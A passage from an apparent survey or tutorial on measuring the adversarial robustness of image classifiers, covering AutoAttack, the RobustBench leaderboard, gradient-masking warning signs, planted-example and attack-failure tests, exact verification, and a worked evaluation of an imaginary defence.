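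Most of the drops were modest, with a median of 4 points among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. But the two highest claimed accuracies in that group, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, well below the Mądry network's 44.0%. Anyone who chose the method with the highest published accuracy would have picked one less robust than the standard method from 2017. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the networks. These differences may explain a change of a point or two, but they can't plausibly explain a drop of 30 points.

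Croce and Hein also adapted the suite to randomised defences, mainly by averaging 20 gradients at each step. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven by more than 10 points.

On one MNIST network, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so no attack could lower the estimate by more than 0.64 points. The designers had trained that network to make such proofs easy, and nobody has as tight a bound for the leading CIFAR-10 networks. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

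### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody has tried one. The standard ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also has an ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5 and separate tables for ordinary image corruption such as noise and blur.

Designers who want to enter a network must have a publicly available paper and share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Designers who have run AutoAttack can get a temporary entry without sharing weights, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it. Croce and colleagues also exclude classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each image, because they know of no standard attack that works well on all of these.

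These rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and DiffPure, among others. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if somebody develops a reliable standard test for such defences. Until then, a defence's absence from RobustBench doesn't show that it is weak.

Part of AutoAttack can fail even on an eligible network. The CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack did better than the gradient-based attacks, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

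RobustBench invites stronger attacks from anyone and lists two figures for each network: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has reached. The second figure matters for MeanSparse, an operation that designers can add to a network that is already trained. It sets internal values that are close to their average to exactly that average, so small changes to those values have no effect and no gradient. Auto-PGD with BPDA gets round this. The table combines RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries with its CIFAR-100 entries:

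| Dataset | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seems to add about 2 points on each dataset. Under the stronger attack it makes both networks slightly worse.

### The leading figures in 2026

The original CIFAR-10 network in that table also ranks first at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues published it in 2024 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it with an additional 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The record has risen by about 7 points since 2021, when the top entry had a best known accuracy of 66.56%.

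For ImageNet, Wang lists Swin-L, a large transformer-based network by Xu and colleagues, in first place. In Wang's test on 5,000 validation images, Swin-L kept 58.3% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 27.6% at the same budget. The two tests weren't identical, but their differences are far too small to explain this gap.

Some 2026 papers report more than 73.71% on CIFAR-10. Two of them illustrate how hard it is to compare such claims with the leaderboard.

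### What a fixed suite can miss

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 8/255, using a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. The network isn't eligible for RobustBench because its oscillators start in random states. Habibi and colleagues tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, with 20 gradients per step.

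Habibi and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, using PGD examples made on an ordinary network, ResNet-50. Although this attack used nothing from the target model, accuracy fell to 70.6%, six points lower than under AutoAttack. They accept that AutoAttack didn't find the worst case here and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

Combining the two attacks would probably lower the measured robust accuracy. The network classifies 86.8% of clean images correctly, so AutoAttack broke about 10% of the test set and the transfer attack about 16%. If the attacks broke no images in common, about 60% of the test set would survive both. The combined figure is between 60% and 71%, and an evaluator could compute it from the saved results without running another attack.

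Habibi and colleagues compare their network with DiffPure, for which they quote 71.3%. That is DiffPure's original figure, which later attacks roughly halved.

Excluding unusual defences makes such failures less likely, but AutoAttack must still be supplemented with other attacks for some of the remaining networks, such as MeanSparse. The automated search by Yao and colleagues beat AutoAttack by a wide margin on defences with unusual components, but offered almost no improvement on leading adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack is therefore a good test of adversarially trained networks with no unusual parts, but is much less reliable for any defence with a new mechanism.

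### Shortened versions

A full run of AutoAttack on a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes run a reduced version. Wang, who had a single consumer graphics card, used 25% of the CIFAR test images, 40 steps per attack instead of 100, and no FAB. Wang discloses these reductions and estimates that they make the figures about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

The estimate looks reasonable for ordinary networks. The leading CIFAR-10 network scored 74.1% in Wang's test, compared with 73.7% on the leaderboard. But with 2,500 images the standard error is about 0.9 points, so small differences between networks mean little. On ImageNet, the network Wang lists as first on the leaderboard scored 58.3%, and the one listed sixth scored 58.5%.

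Shortening the test is riskier when the network contains a new component. Wang's paper proposes replacing a network's final layer with a module that compares each image with an average for each class. The module computes the averages partly from other test images in the same batch, grouped by predicted label. With this module, the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 76.4%.

Wang acknowledges that the module obstructs gradients, because the averages jump when a predicted label changes. The paper therefore uses transfer attacks from two stand-ins, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and adds Square Attack on the real system. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test, but the half-point estimate comes from networks without the module, so it doesn't show how much 60 more steps would lower the 76.4%. Robust accuracy also assumes that the classifier's answer depends only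 on the image, whereas here an image's label can depend on which other images share its batch.

### One budget and one norm

RobustBench ranks networks at a single budget, and the order can change at another. Take two classifiers, A and B, and four test images. The table gives the smallest perturbation that fools each classifier, in steps of 1/255:

| Classifier | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
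|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 75% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 50% | 50% |

One defence may lead at the standard perturbation budget and another at a larger one. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets to see how often this happens. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

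The ranking inevitably changes somewhat with the perturbation budget, since at a budget close to zero it is a ranking by clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above the standard budget. The standard ℓ∞ ranking therefore seems fairly stable for larger perturbations, and the ℓ2 ranking is less stable.

They propose an alternative score based on the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The area under this curve equals the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, counting images the network already misclassifies as zero. This average is 9.25 for A and 9.5 for B. An imaginary best defence takes the larger of the two values for each image (7, 9, 14 and 16), which average 11.5. Dividing each defence's average by 11.5 gives a score of 80% for A and 83% for B.

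The choice of score also affects how real networks rank. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues had 66.7% accuracy and ranked behind two others, the better of which had 67.9%. Over the whole curve, it ranked first with a score of 87.7%, and the next network scored 83.8%.

The new score doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives weight to very large perturbations, some of which may change what the picture shows. B wins in the example only because of images 3 and 4, where it withstands perturbations far above the standard budget. The score also depends on which other networks are in the comparison. Publishing the curve itself avoids both problems and lets readers look at the budgets they care about.

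The norm makes an even bigger difference than the budget. Scionis and colleagues measured these accuracies with 12,000 queries per image, on CIFAR-10 networks that engineers had trained against different kinds of perturbation:

| Trained against | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (Gowal and colleagues) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
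| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

A network near the top of an ℓ∞ leaderboard can have almost no robustness to attacks that concentrate the same kind of perturbation on fewer pixels.

### Sets of attacks with a query limit

Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks that produce such curves in a single run, which AutoAttack can't do. The sets use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger set continues the runs of the smaller one. An evaluator can start with the smallest set and move to a larger one only if the result is unclear.

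The next table covers the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues kept out of the design, with 12,000 queries. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines to get its curves, so the first column is approximate.

| Norm | At least as good as AutoAttack over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Average accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
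|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. AutoAttack keeps its small lead under ℓ∞ partly because Scionis and colleagues optimised their sets for whole curves. The 1.5-point difference under ℓ2 is more interesting because it means the usual ℓ2 figures are somewhat too high, even for well-behaved networks.

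Scionis and colleagues suggest using the small set to reject weak candidates early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries won't change the ranking, since they can only lower the new defence's curve further. The argument is correct for comparisons within this set of attacks, but both curves are upper limits, and a different attack could lower the established defence's curve below the new one's.

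### Relabelled training images

Jung and Szyller (November 2026) object to averages altogether, because an average hides the images that are easiest to attack. They borrow a method from research on privacy, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data. It works like this:

1. Train a reference network and use it to estimate the lowest margin that an attacker could reach on each training image. The estimate is the margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which would be exact for a linear classifier.
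2. Take the images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set in the main test, and replace each one's label with the highest-scoring wrong class. The pixels stay the same.
3. Train the defended network on the altered data.
4. Find the canaries for which the network has learned the false label.
5. Attack those with 20 steps of PGD, aiming for the original, true label.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. The third column is the share of correctly classified ordinary images that a targeted attack could break.

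| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary images broken | False labels learned | True labels restored, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The canaries were much easier to flip than ordinary images and often needed smaller perturbations. With standard adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries flipped back at half the budget. Jung and Szyller conclude that the usual tests miss systematic weaknesses, and that networks with similar robust accuracy can differ greatly in the worst case.

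The last column probably does not measure robustness in the usual sense. Robust accuracy counts correct answers that no perturbation can make wrong, whereas a restored canary is a wrong answer that a perturbation has corrected. The network has seen thousands of correctly labelled images of the true class and only a few with false labels, so the region in which it gives the false answer is probably small. A network that confines a labelling mistake to a tiny region does badly in this audit, although a good classifier should arguably do this. TRADES has the lowest restoration rate, but it also learned nearly all the false labels, so it may simply have memorised them more firmly.

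Choosing images with low margins doesn't explain the whole gap. When Jung and Szyller picked images and false labels at random for TRADES, the attack still restored 52% of the learned canaries, while it broke 39% of ordinary images. This suggests that the false label itself makes a canary easier to flip. Planting canaries also changes the network under test. With standard adversarial training, relabelling 1% of the images lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 81.2%.

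The audit's results are easier to interpret for certified defences, because a successful attack inside a certified radius would refute the certificate. Jung and Szyller found no such attack. With randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions by adding noise, canaries had an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for ordinary images. Jung and Szyller describe the audit as a complement to standard tests and make no claim about the average image.

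### What a perfect score would be

Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy.

They then had people classify the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attribute the human errors to invalid images, which no longer match their original labels. Such images aren't adversarial examples, but AutoAttack can't detect this and counts them as successes.

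If 90% is the practical ceiling, the leading network is about 16 points below it, instead of 26 points below a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues still don't expect larger training runs to close the gap, and Habibi and colleagues cite that conclusion as a reason to look for better architectures.

The human figure isn't strictly comparable with the network's, because AutoAttack optimised the images against a network. For the people in the study, this was a transfer attack. Researchers can't compute gradients through human vision, but a search aimed directly at it might find more mistakes.

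## How to tell whether an attack was strong enough

Even a standard suite such as AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so an evaluator needs evidence about the attack as well as about the network. One easy way to get some is to look for results that should not occur when an attack is working properly.

### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that point to gradient masking:

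- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can correct its course along the way, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. Access to the gradients should help an attack, so they are probably misleading.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Such an attack may replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.
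- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Random perturbations seldom come close to the worst one. If 100,000 of them include a success, a working gradient-based attack should have found one as well.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. The larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise, and it should fall a lot when the budget grows a lot.

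With an unlimited perturbation budget, the evaluator knows in advance that a strong enough attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Comparing two attacks gives weaker evidence, because both may perform poorly. If PGD leaves 62% accuracy and FGSM leaves 75%, PGD is the stronger of the two, but it could still be missing most of the adversarial examples.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide a problem with an attack. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 260 images and random noise fools it on 40. If PGD failed on 12 of those 40, something is wrong with PGD, even though it succeeded far more often overall.

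### A defence that showed none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic and colleagues cite eight later papers that used it as a checklist anyway, and they found a counterexample in one of them, Parametric Noise Injection, whose designers had checked for the five signs and found none. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, and the network learns during adversarial training how much noise to add.

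Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked both versions at ε = 4/255:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, gradients averaged over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | nothing to average |
| with noise in the weights | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Ordinary PGD showed a gain of nearly 10 points, but PGD with averaged gradients showed a loss of 6. The first warning sign was absent, since ordinary PGD still beat FGSM by more than 10 points on the noisy network. The five signs mostly catch attacks that fail badly, and the noise probably weakened this attack without stopping it.

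Popovic and colleagues took the checklist result, which showed no warning signs, from the designers' paper and didn't repeat all five checks on their own networks. Even so, an evaluator who finds no warning signs can't conclude that the gradients are sound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but say that this may not catch every case.

### Planting an adversarial example

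An evaluator can also test an attack on a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build one from the defended network itself:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it. Some are well inside the budget and at least one is exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
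3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points, the other for the points at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Each point at the edge is an adversarial example within the budget, so the attack ought to succeed.
5. Repeat for many images. The test score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.

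The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever hindered the attack before should hinder it again. For the defence that rounds a pixel of 0.5 to the nearest multiple of 0.05, the test could place an adversarial example at 0.6. PGD would still never leave the original image, so it would fail the test, while BPDA would reach 0.6 and pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits are the same size as the old layer's, because very large logits can themselves cause an attack to fail.

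The test would have caught the flaws in eleven of thirteen published defence evaluations, all of which were known to be flawed. Two of those eleven defences had not been broken before. For one of the two, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The code had left the batch normalisation layers in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. With that corrected, and with 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

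The other was a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 99%, and its designers' attack had ignored the detector. To catch this mistake, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version, and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack can't reliably do the second without taking the detector into account. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

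The test missed two flawed evaluations for different reasons. In one, the attack code was sound, but the designers had given it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it corrected the classifier's mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't reveal this error because its two-class classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guessing found more than 75% of the planted examples.

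The test's difficulty depends mainly on how close the new decision boundary is to the planted point. Zimmermann and colleagues ran three attacks on one defence and measured robust accuracies of 32.3% with PGD, 8.2% with Auto-PGD and 0.7% with FAB. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted point, PGD and Auto-PGD found fewer planted examples, while FAB still found all of them. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly all the planted examples, then checking how many random guessing finds with about as many tries. If random guessing does almost as well, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong.

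A failed test doesn't prove that the estimate is far off, because the planted example may be harder to find than the natural ones. Four of the attacks that had broken these defences also failed the test.

### Watching the attack run

The planted-example test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, measure six symptoms and match each with a remedy:

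| Symptom | When the indicator triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| unstable predictions | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | average the gradients |
| silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | return the best image |
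| incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps | more or longer steps |
| transfer failure | the image fools the stand-in but not the real defence | attack the whole defence |
| unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss |

The evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on about ten images, because a full run is pointless until these are sound. After the full run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, then reruns the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, the evaluator tries an unlimited perturbation budget.

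Pintor and colleagues followed this procedure on seven defences, using 100 images for each. These are four of the results:

| Defence | Symptoms in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | all except unavailable gradients and transfer failure | 67% | 9% |
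| ensemble with diverse outputs | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered when PGD was run on an ordinary network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still triggered after the repairs, which suggests that the measured accuracy of 9% was too high. The designers of the first three defences could have found these problems without inventing a new kind of attack. The remedies for transfer failure and unconstrained failure do require a person to work out a suitable loss.

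The indicators may also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with an unlimited budget on five networks from RobustBench, and it failed on two to five of the ten images they tried for each. Their conclusion that the published evaluations of these networks are unreliable seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image, in places that an attack limited to 8/255 never reaches. The automated search by Yao and colleagues also barely improved on AutoAttack for leading adversarially trained networks. A failure with an unlimited budget is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the accuracy at 8/255 is wrong.

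Newer software runs checks of this kind before the attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that 92% of the configurations the tool's screening step flagged for gradient masking did have it. That figure doesn't show how many masked networks the step missed, which matters more to an evaluator who relies on a clean result.

### Comparing attacks with the exact answer

For a small network, a verifier can compute the true robust accuracy, which shows how much an attack missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) do this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by turning the network into equations and inequalities. A typical network is linear except for its ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

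Tjeng and colleagues first work out a lower limit l and an upper limit u for v over all allowed perturbations. If both limits have the same sign, the unit always behaves the same way and is simply linear. Otherwise they introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require the output r to satisfy

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ v,  r ≤ u · a,  r ≤ v − l · (1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to equal v. A solver then searches for an allowed image that the classifier mislabels. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

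Verification time depends mostly on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. Two MNIST networks of the same design each had 4,804 ReLUs. In the one trained to be easy to verify, an average of 121 could switch, and verifying each image took 3.5 seconds. In the adversarially trained one, 546 could switch, and each image took 136 seconds.

The next table compares PGD with the exact answer on MNIST. Tjeng and colleagues used one network design and trained it separately for each budget.

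| ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.3 points |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.1 points |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 3.1 points |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 9.8 points |

PGD was most likely to fail on images whose closest adversarial example lay near the edge of the budget. On a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 23.5%, while the true figure was between 22.4% and 22.7%. The true figure is a range because the solver ran out of time on a few images. PGD can be accurate to within about one percentage point on a network with usable gradients, but the result at ε = 0.4 shows it can also be much further off. All the networks in the table were trained to be easy to verify, so these gaps may not carry over to networks trained in other ways.

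In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack against a verifier that finds the smallest perturbation producing a chosen wrong label. They used MNIST networks with only 72 hidden units, and only 38 of the 90 searches finished. Across those 38, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance on an ordinary network was 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. An evaluator relying on the attack at a budget of 0.04 could therefore have counted a vulnerable image as robust.

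In many individual cases, the true minimum perturbation was 30% to 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had started in the wrong direction and settled on a worse solution, and random starts didn't help much. When it did badly for one target class, it often did badly for others on the same image. Verification also showed that adversarial training had worked. On the 35 cases the verifier solved for both the original and the adversarially trained network, training raised the smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, so the gain on this tiny network was not a result of masking.

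Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, at least for some questions. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) include CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million weights and an ImageNet network with 138 million. But some questions about the ImageNet network involve changing only one pixel. The vision transformer benchmark tests CIFAR-10 networks with two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy at a budget of 1/255. None of the benchmarks involves computing the exact robust accuracy of a leading CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

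A verifier can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, checks the verifiers for errors, and Talluri notes that it revealed bugs in three established ones.

### An evaluation in order

For most networks, then, the evaluator has to rely on attacks and on checks of those attacks. The following procedure draws mainly on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, with the newer tests added:

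1. State the threat model and report clean accuracy. If the defence rejects suspicious images, report how many clean ones it rejects too.
2. Try the attack where the answer is known. It should succeed almost every time on the same network without the defence, and it should find planted examples. If the attack is new, also try it on a defence that somebody has already broken.
3. Inspect the gradients on a few images and repair them if they are zero or unstable. If the defence is random, fix its random choices and check that the attack then succeeds.
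4. Attack the complete defence with a loss that suits it. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and try other step sizes and random starts.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.
6. Run different kinds of attack, including one that uses only scores, one that uses only labels, a transfer attack from a very similar network, and at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.
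7. Compare the results image by image. If these attacks break images that the main attack missed, go back to step 3.
8. Count an image as robust only if it survived every attack, and publish the settings, code and weights.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences fail to satisfy some.

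Suppose the designers of an imaginary CIFAR-10 defence report 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, using PGD with cross-entropy. An evaluator repeats the test on 1,000 images and adds other attacks. The last column gives the results after a repair:

| Test | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 58% | 47% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 62% | 24% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 8/255 | 62% | 19% |
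| PGD, 400 steps, 8/255 | 62% | 19% |
| PGD, 400 steps, 16/255 | 60% | 2% |
| PGD, 400 steps, unlimited budget | 31% | 0% |
| transfer attack, 8/255 | 55% | 55% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 41% | 41% |
| 10,000 random perturbations, 8/255 | 84% | 84% |
| share of planted examples found | 35% | 99% |

The middle column has all five warning signs. FGSM and two black-box attacks each lower accuracy more than PGD does. Doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only 2 points, and accuracy is still 31% with an unlimited budget. Random noise leaves accuracy at 84%, but in the saved results, 12 of the 40 images it broke had survived PGD. The only reassuring result is that PGD gives the same accuracy at 20, 200 and 400 steps, but a stuck attack would also produce that result.

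The evaluator can already reject the 62% figure. The model correctly classifies only 36% of the images under every attack at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36%.

The evaluator inspects ten images to find the cause. Three have a gradient of exactly zero because the logits are so large that the probabilities round to 0 and 1. The last column shows the results after replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. PGD now beats every other attack, more steps help until about 200, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. The attack finds 99% of the planted examples, compared with 6% for random guessing.

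The other attacks break only one image that PGD missed, which leaves robust accuracy at 18.9%. The evaluator can report that figure as an upper limit, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The warning signs no longer appear, but Parametric Noise Injection showed none either, so if this defence had a random component, the evaluator would still need to average the gradients over it.
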